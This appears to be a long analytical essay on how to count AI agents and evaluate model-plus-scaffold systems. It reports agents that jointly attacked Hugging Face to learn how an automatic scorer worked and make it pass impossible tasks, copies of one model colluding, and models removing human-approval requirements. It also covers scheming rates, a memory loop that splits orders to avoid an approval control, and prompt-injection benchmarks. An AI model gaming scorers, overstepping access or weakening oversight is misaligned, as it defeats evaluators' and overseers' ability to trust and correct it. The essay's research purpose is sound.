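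METR found that agents with impossible tasks shared the goal of finding a general way to make the automatic scorer pass them. The test's creators had not meant to set impossible tasks, but they estimate that 30–40% of its targets cannot be broken into by the intended route. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and many joined because they thought the research would be useful and were inclined to help their peers. They also overestimated how strict the scorer was. As far as METR could tell, they could have obtained full marks with a simpler cheat they had already found.

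Several of the agents' actions fit the idea of a single larger agent. One agent passed its notes to another that had the same task and more of its budget left. The successor then organised much of the group's research, and for a time it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work from this successor, directly or through other agents. Some agents put their own tasks at risk by running experiments to produce information for the rest. METR believes the group reached several results that even a very long-running single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached.

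But other behaviour looks more like cooperation between separate agents. METR found a few trades, in which one agent offered to help another if it helped in return. Agents overwrote each other's work and complained about it. One announced a plan, allowed about forty seconds for objections and went ahead when none came. The agents also ran into a version of the identity problem themselves. After one accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages. At least one agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious.

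The sacrifices seem to be the best evidence of a shared goal, but how much they show depends on what the agents had to lose. Suppose an agent gives the others' success a weight $w$ compared with its own, where 0 means it ignores them and 1 means it values their success as much as its own. It will accept a cost $c$ to itself for a benefit $b$ to the others only if

$$w\,b > c, \quad \text{or} \quad w > \frac{c}{b}$$

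So a sacrifice shows that $w$ is fairly large only if the agent gave up a lot. Many of the agents that took these risks believed that they had already spoiled their own chances, and recruiters told them so when asking for volunteers. For them $c$ was close to zero, so even a slight inclination to help would have been enough. One agent with more to lose had proposed a way for agents to gather information for the group as they finished their tasks. When its own turn came, it put the risk to its task at perhaps more than 20% and the chance that the attempt would help at less than 5%, and it dropped the idea.

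The three obvious ways of counting the agents each leave something out:

| Boundary | Agents on the board | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Two | Trades and conflicts between copies of the same model |
| Separate run | About 1,200 | Experiments that put an agent's own task at risk for the group |
| Shared goal | One for the work on the scorer, many for the individual tasks | Which goal would win if they conflicted |

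The group was probably the most useful unit for someone trying to stop the attack. Stopping the agent that started the board would have achieved little once its successor had the notes. Early on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped at the same time for reasons METR could not determine. Activity then fell sharply, though a lack of useful findings from Hugging Face also contributed.

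METR could not establish why the agents behaved as a group. A researcher told the investigators that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they accepted one another's requests, but the agreed scope of the investigation excluded how the behaviour arose. A trained habit of helping, a shared goal or a temporary alliance between agents with the same problem would each have produced much of what METR saw. The sudden stop also came before what might have been the most informative stage, when each agent would have had to decide what to submit for its own task.

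The evidence has other gaps. OpenAI supplied the records and found most of them by searching for agents that had used the board, so they can't show how the tens of thousands of agents that didn't find it would have behaved if they had. The records were also too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. They warn that its summaries may exaggerate how well the agents coordinated, which makes the summaries weaker evidence that the 1,200 agents shared a single purpose.

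### Reading goals from behaviour

The main objection to thick identity is that drawing boundaries by goals may be unrealistic if three investigators with more than a thousand records of agents' reasoning could not tell a shared goal from an alliance. Arbel and colleagues state part of this objection themselves. Nobody can yet read a model's goals from its weights, so an observer has to infer them from behaviour. Two copies can behave alike while pursuing different goals, or differently while pursuing the same one.

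The toner and furniture assistants might both choose supplier B every week, one because B is cheapest and the other because a rule in its prompt names B. They would look like one agent until B raised its prices and the first assistant switched suppliers. They might also share the goal of reducing the year's spending but behave differently, with one buying in bulk and the other buying as little as possible. Grouping by goals can also include too much. The method of Kenton and colleagues, for example, could treat the office manager and her software as one agent.

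Goals can also change too quickly for a count of agents to stay accurate. When OpenAI started its test, it had reason to regard each run as separate, but within three days several hundred of them were working on one project. A list of agents could therefore become wrong within days even if nobody had changed the software. Arbel and colleagues discuss related difficulties, such as an agent that has its weights, instructions and memory replaced one at a time, or a copy that inherits only part of the original's history.

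Arbel and colleagues reply that no outsider needs to read the goals. They propose a new kind of company, owned by people and run by AI systems, through which the systems would hold money and computing power. They expect the systems to sort themselves into units with coherent goals. Almost any goal requires resources, so an AI system that controls some will want to share full control only with systems it is confident have the same goals.

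Arbel and colleagues give the example of two threads of the same model, one instructed to book a flight to Istanbul and the other to Copenhagen. The Istanbul thread controls the money. It might let the other thread compare the prices of cars to the airport, then book one, and give it more authority only as it becomes confident that their goals agree. If it gives authority to a thread with different goals, the two will spend the money on conflicting projects until they can't pay for the computing power they run on. Arbel and colleagues expect such failures to remove the badly organised groups, leaving mostly groups whose leading members share the same goals. A fine on such a group would fall on the unit that had the goals.

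This is an ingenious reply, since it replaces a measurement that nobody can make with a process that doesn't need it. But it leaves much of the problem to the AI systems. Arbel and colleagues accept that the systems may not know their own goals, and that a model which can predict an exact copy of itself may be unable to judge another company's model. Selection is supposed to correct the mistakes, but it works through failures, and some would harm other people before the group ran out of money. Selection also rewards holding on to resources, which a group good at concealing its offences could do as well as an honest one.

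The problem with the second pair of twins could also arise between companies. Suppose copies of one model run two of these companies and don't mind which one achieves their goal. One company could take the legal risks and pay the fines while the other kept the money. Arbel and colleagues expect the cost of registering and funding each company, and the inconvenience of dividing up the work, to discourage AI systems from creating a company for every copy. That may stop them from creating thousands of companies, but this scheme needs only two.

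A more modest reply is that overseers rarely need to know all of a system's goals. The purchasing company wants to know whether suspending one assistant would deter the pair. It could study this in a test account by having the toner assistant choose between meeting its own savings target and letting the furniture assistant save a larger amount. By varying the two sums, the company could estimate the weight $w$ that the toner assistant gives to the furniture assistant's success. The toner assistant would need to have something to lose, unlike many of the volunteers in July. The estimate would hold only for conditions like those in the test, and a model that recognised the test might behave differently in ordinary work.

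Where even this is impractical, the company can choose whichever assumption is safer for each decision. If it uses one copy of a model to check another's payments, it should assume that the two might cooperate, and have a person or a different kind of program check some of the payments too. If it treats one copy's good behaviour as evidence about the rest, it should assume that their goals might differ, and test more than one. The company would then treat the same two copies as one agent for the first decision and as two for the second.

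## Whether results for the bare model hold for the whole system

A company choosing a model for its purchasing assistant can look up dozens of published test scores. Most come from testers who put questions straight to the model or ran it in a simple scaffold of their own, but the assistant will run in a different scaffold. The company can mostly rely on tests of the model if the published scores predict how it behaves in the assistant's scaffold; otherwise, somebody has to test the assistant itself.

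A model's output depends on its weights, its prompt and some randomness. A scaffold can therefore change a test result only by changing the prompt (for example, leaving out half the question) or what happens to the output (for example, blocking a payment).

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve every game, and a model's score depends partly on how many actions it needs compared with them. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by the test's maker, ARC Prize, reports that OpenAI's new model, Astra, scored 62.7% in what ARC Prize calls its Standard harness and 99.9% in its Provider Adapter harness.

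The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. It lets the model carry forward notes, and the model has to decide what to write in them. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next, in a form that ARC Prize cannot read, and it uses compaction when the conversation grows long. ARC Prize ran both at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

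| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Rounded cost, Standard harness | Rounded cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

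TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. With effort set to none, there should be little reasoning to preserve, yet the score still rose from 35.2% in the Standard harness to 96.7% in the adapter. Compaction may account for much of that gain, but the scores don't separate its effect from that of preserving reasoning.

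OpenAI had already found a similar effect in an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping messages, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

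The two organisations drew different conclusions. ARC Prize holds that the Standard harness shows how models compare through one minimal interface, while the adapter shows how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. It will now publish both scores. It thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness, and it does not claim that Astra is such a system. OpenAI concluded in July that tests rarely measure a model in isolation, and recommended comparing models with the settings OpenAI uses in its own products. Its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, claims that the model "saturates" the benchmark.

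The announcement mentions the changed settings in a footnote, but its table puts Astra's 99.9% next to 7.8% for Sol, which came from the Standard harness. In that harness Astra scored 62.7%, so 54.9 points of the apparent 92.1-point improvement appear when only the model changes. The other 37.2 appear when the harness changes too. Even this division depends on the order of the steps, because the adapter might have been worth more or less to Sol than to Astra. (In OpenAI's July experiment a similar change was worth 25 points to Sol, but on different games.)

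The Standard score is still useful, though, because it partly measures whether a model writes down what it will need later. A purchasing assistant that starts each morning with only its notes file needs that skill. A company whose scaffold discards the model's reasoning should expect performance closer to the lower score.

Models can also score so high in a strong harness that the scores no longer distinguish them. Strands Agents, which makes agent software, claims 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 in its own harness, compared with 30.16% in ARC Prize's. This figure deserves caution because it is a vendor's claim about its own product. If it is right, two models that were 32 points apart in the Standard harness are level in harnesses that suit them.

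### Six models in four arrangements

Comparisons like these involve one or two models at a time. To find out whether a scaffold's effect depends on the model inside it, an experimenter has to put several models through the same tasks in several scaffolds. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, did this with six models from early 2026 and four arrangements:

- In a direct call, the model received the question and answered it.
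- In ReAct, a common agent loop, the model could reason in steps and use a calculator, a text search of its own prompt and a scratchpad, for up to five rounds.
- In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticised the first answer, and the first copy could then revise it once.
- In map-reduce, the model split the question into sub-questions, separate calls answered them, and a final call combined the answers.

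Gringras checked ordinary competence by asking all six models 500 factual questions about AI in each arrangement, for a total of 12,000 answers. No scaffold significantly lowered accuracy. A result for simple recall may therefore carry over quite well to the whole system, unlike a result for learning a game over hundreds of moves, where the scaffold determines what the model can remember.

The main experiment used four safety benchmarks with 2,617 items in total. BBQ tests for social bias, and TruthfulQA tests for common misconceptions. The third, made from XSTest and OR-Bench, tests whether a model refuses harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. The fourth measures sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever opinion the user has expressed. Running every item on six models in four arrangements gave 62,808 answers, of which 60,112 remained after exclusions. Gringras publicly registered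 his hypotheses and main analysis before collecting the data, which made it harder to pick an analysis afterwards for its striking result. He also decided in advance to count differences within two percentage points in either direction as negligible.

This table gives the share of safe answers in direct calls and the change, in percentage points, under each scaffold:

| Model | Direct | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
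|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |
| All answers | 75.9% | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

(Gemini's row leaves out sycophancy, because the provider had served a different Gemini model for those questions.)

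On average, ReAct and the critic made almost no difference, and both effects fell within the two-point margin. Map-reduce produced about one extra unsafe answer in every 14 answers. It also nearly erased the difference between some models, such as Opus and Llama 4, where Opus led by 18.2 points in direct calls but by 1.8 under map-reduce.

### The missing answer options

Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, and this mattered a great deal. Suppose a passage mentions that an older and a younger clerk both asked about the new printer, and the question is which of them is bad with technology. The options are the older clerk, the younger clerk and "cannot be determined". A map-reduce scaffold might send one call the sub-question "Who is likely to struggle with a new printer?" without the third option. The final call gets all three options, but it also gets an answer to the sub-question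 that names one of the clerks.

Gringras traced the text through 150 map-reduce runs. Half of the original questions contained markers for answer options. Among the calls that answered sub-questions, markers appeared in none of 150, 3 of 148 and 5 of 125 inputs, depending on the call's place in the sequence. He then changed the scaffold so that every call received the options, with an instruction to consider them, and tested five models on 200 items from BBQ and TruthfulQA:

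| Model | Safe in direct calls | Safe under map-reduce | Safe with options restored | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

In total, the models lost 173 safe answers under map-reduce and recovered 103 of them, about 60%. Missing options therefore explain much of the fall on these two benchmarks, though the added instruction may also have contributed to the recovery. The remaining loss varies considerably between models.

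Map-reduce largely gave the models a worse version of the question, so it would be a stretch to conclude that it made them more biased or less honest. But a company that used the same scaffold would still get the worse answers. If the purchasing assistant used one model call to compare prices and left out the rule that it may decline all the quotes, it might buy something it shouldn't, whatever the model's underlying tendencies.

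The form of a question can affect results even without a scaffold like this. In a smaller experiment with five models, Gringras gave the same items with and without answer options. Removing the options raised the share of safe answers from 94.3% to 99.2% on BBQ and from 33.7% to 53.3% on the sycophancy items. GPT-5.2 was the least sycophantic model in the multiple-choice version, and Claude Opus 4.6 was the least sycophantic in the open-ended one. However, a program scored the multiple-choice answers and another model judged the open-ended ones, so some of the difference may come from the scoring.

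### Averages that hide opposite effects

The critic's average effect was near zero, but some of its effects on individual tests were large. On TruthfulQA, it raised the share of truthful answers by 4.1 points. On BBQ items where the passage does state the answer, it lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9%. A follow-up experiment suggests that the instructions caused this drop. Gringras kept the number of model calls the same and changed only how forcefully the prompt asked for a review of bias. The most forceful version lowered BBQ accuracy in all six models, by 2.3 points for Opus and 22.0 for Mistral, because the models answered too often that nobody could tell. A purchasing company could have the same problem if it told a checker to look very hard for fraud and the checker began rejecting honest invoices.

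Sycophancy gives the clearest case. In direct calls, Opus gave an answer independent of the user's opinion 49.0% of the time, and Llama 4 did so 11.0% of the time. Under map-reduce the figures were 32.2% and 29.8%. Opus lost 16.8 points and Llama 4 gained 18.8, so their average change is

$$\frac{-16.8 + 18.8}{2} = +1.0$$

A tester who saw only this average would conclude that the scaffold hardly matters. The useful number is the difference between the two changes:

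$$(32.2 - 49.0) - (29.8 - 11.0) = -35.6$$

The effect of the scaffold depends on the model, which statisticians call an interaction. With 500 questions for each combination, the margin of error on that figure would be about eight points either way if all the answers were independent, so chance is a poor explanation. Both models ended up near 30%. The scaffold may have removed or diluted the text that had made them behave differently, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

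Gringras calculates that the choice of benchmark accounts for 15.1% of the variation in the answers and the choice of scaffold for 0.5%. This difference is not a strong argument for ignoring scaffolds. The benchmark's share is large partly because some benchmarks are much harder than others. The scaffold's share reflects its average effect, which can hide the interaction. If a scaffold raised one model's score by 20 points and lowered another's by 20, its share would be zero.

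Gringras also estimated how reliable a single safety score combined from all four benchmarks would be. The estimate was 0.251 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. He concludes that nobody should use one such score to decide whether to release a model, and that each configuration needs its own test.

### How far to trust the study

Gringras, the sole author, used Claude Opus 4.6 as the main model for building the test software, and Opus is also one of the six models he tested. Small decisions in the software could have favoured Opus's way of answering without anyone noticing. Automated scoring, public code and the registered plan reduce this risk. The main result also holds when Opus is excluded, although the fall under map-reduce shrinks from 7.3 points to 5.6. Gringras asks for an independent team to repeat the work with software built by a different model.

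Some of the study's numbers have changed between versions. In an earlier account, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* (2026), the five models scored 83.0% on the multiple-choice version of BBQ, which made the gap between the two formats 16.2 points. In the October paper the gap is 4.8. The sycophancy figures for Opus and Llama 4 stayed the same. Gringras also added the sycophancy benchmark after registering his plan, when he realised that the items he had first chosen tested factual knowledge. (Those items became the factual check.)

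The scaffolds are also simpler than those in most products. None retrieved outside documents or kept a memory between tasks, and even in the ReAct scaffold the models used a tool in only about a quarter of the runs. The models only answered questions. An assistant may correctly answer a question about forged invoices and still pay one, so these results may not predict how a system will act.

### Small changes to office files

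Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2026), in *Boiling the Frog*, tested what models do when they can change files. They gave each model a simulated office folder and three tools, for listing, reading and writing files. A simulated employee then made a series of requests. In one example, the employee asks for a summary of the folder, then for an explanation of the rules for releasing software, then for a harmless correction to one number. The employee then applies some pressure about a deadline, and finally asks for a change that would remove the requirement for human approval.

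The benchmark has 157 such sequences, 22 of which contain only harmless requests. A failure counts only if the file ends up in a state that Bisconti and colleagues had defined as unsafe, whatever the model tells the employee. A model that warns about safety and then makes the edit has therefore still failed. Where simple rules couldn't settle a case, another AI model compared the files before and after the edit without seeing what the tested model had said.

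Across nine models, 44.4% of the risky requests led to an unsafe file. Claude Haiku 4.5 did best, at 20.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did worst, at 92.9%. The worst category was loss of control, which covers edits that weaken human supervision. It averaged 93.3%, and six of the nine models, including two that did well overall, produced an unsafe file every time. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that such edits look like routine office work, and that developers have put more effort into training models to recognise dangerous chemistry or hacking.

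The nine-model comparison used one harness. For four of the models, Bisconti and colleagues repeated the test in harnesses that people use in practice:

| Model | Unsafe files in the benchmark's own harness | Unsafe files in other harnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 92.9% | Hermes 91.0%, OpenClaw 91.0% |
| GLM 5.1 | 20.6% | Hermes 21.8%, OpenClaw 23.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.5% | Claude Code 24.4% |
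| GPT-5.3 Codex | 23.1% | Codex 3.8% |

For the first three models, the result from one harness was a good guide to the others. Haiku's increase in Claude Code amounts to about six sequences, which a second run could easily reverse. GPT-5.3 Codex looks like a triumph for its harness until one checks what happened to the harmless requests. Bisconti and colleagues do this with a Safe Agency Score:

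$$\text{score} = \text{harmless tasks done correctly} \times \max(\text{harmless edits made} - \text{unsafe edits made},\ 0)$$

In the benchmark's own harness, GPT-5.3 Codex changed files in response to 91.9% of harmless requests and made unsafe changes in response to 23.1% of risky ones. This gave it a score of 68.5%, the best of the nine models. In the Codex harness it scored only 0.6% because it had almost stopped editing files, so it made few useful changes as well as few unsafe ones.

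This result is also about capability, because the same model went from useful to nearly useless when its harness changed, although both harnesses were supposed to let it edit files. The experiment doesn't show whether something in the Codex harness blocked the edits or the model stopped attempting them.

Bisconti and colleagues ran each sequence only once per model and harness, so they can't separate small effects from chance. The Gemini results in OpenClaw also come from a partial run that they later repaired. They didn't test the models on the same risky requests in plain conversation, which would have been the direct comparison with a bare model. They mention that Haiku assisted with 8.9% of requests about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons in a text-only benchmark and failed 40% of the related sequences in the office folder, but the requests were different, so the comparison is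 only suggestive.

A safeguard that acts on a model's output can also help some models more than others. In an internal OpenAI test of computer use, built from tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour, GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved in 22.0% of cases alone and in 4.3% with AutoReview, a check that can refuse an action. Astra misbehaved in 2.4% alone and 1.8% with the check. AutoReview therefore lowered the rate by 17.7 percentage points for Sol and 0.6 for Astra. OpenAI ran this test on its own products, but the pattern makes sense because a check has less to catch when the model makes fewer mistakes. Astra misbehaved less than Sol both with and without AutoReview, and Astra without it did better than Sol with it.

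### Benchmarks that disagree about which model is safest

Even if a scaffold left every score unchanged, a company would still have to know which scores to look at. Li, Fung and colleagues examined 40 benchmarks and ran twelve models on four of them in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026). In AgentHarm, users ask for harmful tasks. AgentDojo and InjecAgent hide malicious instructions in material that the agent reads, such as a fraudster's email to the purchasing assistant. ODCV-Bench gives the agent a performance target that is easier to meet by breaking a rule.

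Li and colleagues ranked twelve models on each of four benchmarks and measured the agreement with Kendall's *W*, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical. They found *W* = 0.10 (*p* = 0.94). Four random rankings would give 0.25 on average, so there was no sign that a model's place on one benchmark predicted its place on another. Twelve models is a small sample, and if several had nearly equal scores, small errors could have changed their order. Still, a company that chose its model for refusing harmful requests would have no reason to expect it to resist a fraudulent email.

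This disagreement weakens one argument for testing the model alone, that safety is a stable trait that shows up everywhere. It doesn't directly favour testing whole systems, because the models may have different strengths and all four benchmarks test agents with tools. A company that tested its complete assistant on AgentHarm alone still wouldn't know how it would do on the other three.

The survey also shows that little of this testing resembles ordinary use. Thirty-four of the 40 benchmarks run in sandboxes (isolated test environments), and only one uses live systems. Twenty-six allow only a limited set of tools. Twenty-four don't measure whether the agent remains useful, so those 24 could not have detected the problem with GPT-5.3 Codex.

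Two of the studies that Li and colleagues summarise suggest that a system's tools and structure can greatly affect results. Hopman and colleagues (2026) looked for scheming, in which a model covertly works against the people supervising it. Removing one tool reduced the scheming rate from 59% to 3%. Arora and colleagues (2025) found that attacks on a coding benchmark succeeded 62.5% of the time against a single agent and 83.7% against a group of agents with a central coordinator. In both cases, a test of the bare model would have given a poor estimate.

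### What each view can claim

These results best support the view that the whole system should be assessed. Astra's two scores, the sycophancy reversal and the collapse of GPT-5.3 Codex all show that testing one configuration can mislead a tester about another. Gringras recommends testing the model and scaffold together, as do Bisconti and colleagues. But none of this requires calling the combination an agent.

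The case for judging the model separately is weaker, but some evidence supports it. A scaffold that passes the full question to the model often changes the average result very little. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite made unsafe edits about nine times out of ten in all three harnesses, so a company could have ruled it out after testing it in just one. Bad results seem to be more informative than good ones. A model that readily removes a safety rule in a simple scaffold will probably do so in another unless something stops it, whereas a good result may depend on an instruction or check that another scaffold leaves out. The results also support the proposal to compare models in a standard scaffold, provided nobody treats the score as a forecast for a particular product.

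Those who favor inspecting the parts can cite the missing answer options. Gringras found the step that dropped the text and restored it, which recovered most of Opus's loss without changing the weights. Bisconti and colleagues make the related point that ordinary controls on who may change which file should often prevent the unsafe edits. But restoring the options recovered none of Llama 4's loss, and the same critic's instructions lowered one model's score by 2 points and another's by 22. Even an inspector who fully understood the scaffold would have had to run each model in it to learn these effects.

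These experiments are of little use to someone who groups processes by their goals, because they count answers and edits. A model that gives in to a user's opinion more often under map-reduce has not necessarily acquired a new goal. The scheming study is the most relevant, but a model may need a certain tool to carry out a goal it already has, so removing the tool could change the model's behaviour without changing the goal.

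### Predicting a combination that nobody has tested

The disagreement between the model view and the whole-system view comes down to prediction, and an experiment could test it. Suppose a laboratory has six models and six scaffolds, which makes 36 combinations. It tests all six models in a plain scaffold, written 0, and one reference model *r* in all six scaffolds. That takes 11 combinations. For any other model *m* in scaffold *h*, it then predicts

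$$\hat{s}(m,h) = s(m,0) + \big[s(r,h) - s(r,0)\big]$$

It assumes that a scaffold adds or subtracts the same amount for every model, then tests the other 25 combinations and measures how far off the predictions were.

Existing results show that using the change in one model's rate to predict another's can work or fail badly. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's rate of unsafe files falls by 1.9 points when it moves to the Hermes harness, so the prediction for GLM 5.1 is 20.6 − 1.9 = 18.7%. The actual rate was 21.8%, which is close enough for most purposes. Under map-reduce, Opus's sycophancy rate falls by 16.8 points, so the prediction for Llama 4 is 11.0 − 16.8 = −5.8%, which is impossible. A formula that uses odds can't give a negative rate, but it would predict about 6%, still far from the actual 29.8%.

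If nearly all the predictions fell within a margin agreed in advance, testers could assess models and scaffolds separately and save most of the cost. If the predictions were far off, by amounts that differed between models, each configuration would need its own test. The laboratory could then look for text that a scaffold had dropped and restore it, as Gringras did. If restoring the text eliminated the errors, that would support inspecting the parts and what passes between them. Any errors that remained would support testing the whole system.

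The tasks would have to use the scaffold's tools and memory, since results on simple questions may hold under almost any scaffold. They should include harmless jobs as well as risky ones, so that an assistant that does nothing cannot pass for a safe one. The laboratory would also need many runs. Each check compares four measured rates, and with 500 tasks per combination, random error could move the result by almost nine points either way. Reducing this to about five points would take around 1,500 tasks per combination, or 54,000 runs for all 36 combinations, slightly fewer than Gringras scored.

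## Whether memory gives the system goals of its own

The scaffolds in Gringras's experiment kept no memory between tasks, so earlier answers could not affect later ones. But if a company tests a purchasing assistant with a notes file in June, by December the assistant will have six months of its own notes to read, and it may behave differently even though nobody has changed its weights. If the notes can give the assistant goals that neither its training nor the company supplied, testing the model without its notes will miss them. Anyone who counts agents by their goals would also have to read the notes.

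An assistant's behaviour can change without its goal changing. If its memory contains a note that supplier B has closed, the assistant will buy from supplier A, but it may still be aiming for the lowest price. The note "always use supplier A" only gives it a rule to follow. It would have something closer to a new goal if it came to favour fast delivery over low prices in cases that no note covers, and looked for another fast supplier when the usual one slowed down. Most experiments on memory measure changes in behaviour without distinguishing between these cases.

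### From one order to a standing habit

Suppose the office needs $640 of paper, which is above the $500 limit, and the clerk who approves large payments is on holiday. The office manager types that the assistant may split the order just this once. It places two orders of $320, and she thanks it. The episode could then turn into a habit:

1. At the end of the job, the model summarises what happened: "Large orders: split to avoid delay. Manager pleased." The summary leaves out the clerk's holiday and the words "just this once".
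2. The scaffold saves the summary in the notes file.
3. Three weeks later the office needs $900 of chairs. The retrieval system finds the line because it concerns large orders.
4. The model reads the line. Nothing in it shows whether it records a past event or gives an instruction, and the model treats it as an instruction.
5. The assistant places two orders of $450 without asking the clerk, and both payments go through.
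6. The model writes another line: "Split a large order again. No problems."

The next search finds two lines in favour of splitting. After a few months there may be a dozen such lines, and the assistant routinely avoids a control the company never meant to remove.

Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic*, describe this cycle with update rules much like those in *AI Agent Systems*, which is by a different Xu. If $o_t$ is what the agent observes at step $t$, $S_t$ its stored state and $a_t$ its action, the store changes like this:

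$$S_{t+1} = \Phi(S_t, o_t, a_t)$$

Each action can change what is stored in the system's memory, which then affects the next action, so the system's behaviour can drift while the model's weights stay the same.

Much can go wrong when a system summarises what it has stored. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that maintaining a memory can change which information survives, what source it is attributed to, and what the system may use it for. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. One email offers an employee £15,000 in severance pay and another offers a colleague £25,000. The stored summary reads "£15K–£25K for European staff". When a third employee asks what to expect, the assistant promises £20,000, a figure that appears in neither email. Repeated summaries can also change how strong a stored preference seems. *Governing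 Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) illustrates this but does not measure how often it happens.

A saved line has no effect until it reaches the prompt, and scaffolds differ in how often they retrieve from memory. In *Memory in the Loop*, Khan and Lipizzi (2026) tested agents on a planning task. The agents saved up to 17 items but read the store only once per run, through a search that returned at most eight. In another of their designs, the scaffold checked the store before every action. A saved line about splitting orders would have far more influence in that design.

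At the end of the cycle, an action becomes material for later learning. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how a procedure that an agent reuses can shape which procedures it learns next. (People can also plant entries in a store deliberately, but the cycle doesn't need an attacker.)

Chance may play a large part in where the cycle leads. Suppose the notes begin with one line about a split order and one about an order the clerk approved. For each large order, the assistant picks a line at random, does what it describes and adds another line of the same kind. If it splits the first order, the chance that it splits the second rises to two in three. It therefore has a 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 chance of splitting both orders, and the same chance of sending both to the clerk. In this process, which mathematicians call Pólya's urn, the share of split orders settles in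 the long run, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere from 0% to 100%.

A real model doesn't copy its notes at random, and the company might notice the split payments. But the example shows how two assistants could start with the same weights and notes and end up with opposite habits. Nobody could have predicted which assistant would develop which habit by inspecting them on the first day.

### New beliefs and effective goals

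Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, argues that memory can change a system's goals as well as its habits. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Agents that learn on the job are more useful than agents that don't, so developers will build them. A person who could form no new memories would struggle in most office jobs.
2. A conclusion is worth saving only if it would change what the agent does.
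3. Most saved conclusions help the agent pursue the goals it already has, but some change what those goals apply to.
4. An agent's effective goals can therefore change without any further training.

Herd compares this to a child who finds out that meat comes from killing animals and becomes a vegetarian. An AI agent trained to be helpful, harmless and honest towards people might similarly conclude that "people" includes some animals or some AI systems, and save that conclusion to its memory. Its values would have the same wording but would apply to different beings.

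During training, a developer chooses the tasks and can remove those that reward bad habits, but after release the agent learns from whatever work the customer gives it. A purchasing assistant praised for speed may learn to skip checks, much as a salesperson on commission may learn to exaggerate.

An agent may also reason about its own instructions. If the company wants low prices and good relations with suppliers, and the two conflict, the model might decide that the company really wants fewer delays. If the model has memory, that conclusion can outlast the conversation and guide every later order. If the toner and furniture models share a notes file, one model's conclusion can guide the other too.

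These changes would be harder to detect in a system that learned by adjusting its weights, whereas a person can read a notes file and delete a line from it. But text is also easy to copy, so notes that have changed one assistant could change another in the same way without anyone copying weights.

Herd's argument leaves open whether the goal itself has changed. The child may have cared about animals all along and just learned a fact about meat. One way to tell is to correct the belief. If the purchasing assistant avoids supplier B because of a false report about B's labour practices, and buys from B again once someone corrects the report, its goals probably stayed the same. If it still avoids B and finds new reasons, something other than that belief has changed.

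In April 2025 Herd had little evidence beyond anecdotes, such as reports of ChatGPT claiming to be self-aware and to want to survive. He knew of no agent that directed its own long-term learning, and he asked for experiments on how beliefs and values change in agents with memory. Products that write their own notes are now common, and researchers have run several such experiments, though most look at only part of the cycle.

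### What ordinary conversations add to the notes

Xu and colleagues studied the writing stage. They gave an agent running on OpenClaw simulated 24-turn conversations about everyday tasks, with no attacks, and then compared its stored files with the earlier versions. A Harm Score counted edits that weakened confirmation requirements, expanded tool use or removed checks on what the agent does by itself. Edits to the main memory and core instructions counted three times as much as edits to short-term notes.

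All four models made such edits. After the routine conversations, the average score was 3.90 for Grok 4.20, 4.52 for Kimi K2.5, 5.47 for GPT-5.4 and 6.66 for MiniMax M2.7. Xu and colleagues also found risky edits when they based the conversations on real users' exchanges. They attribute the problem to overgeneralisation, in which the agent turns a one-off request into a permanent default. The purchasing assistant's note about splitting orders would be an example.

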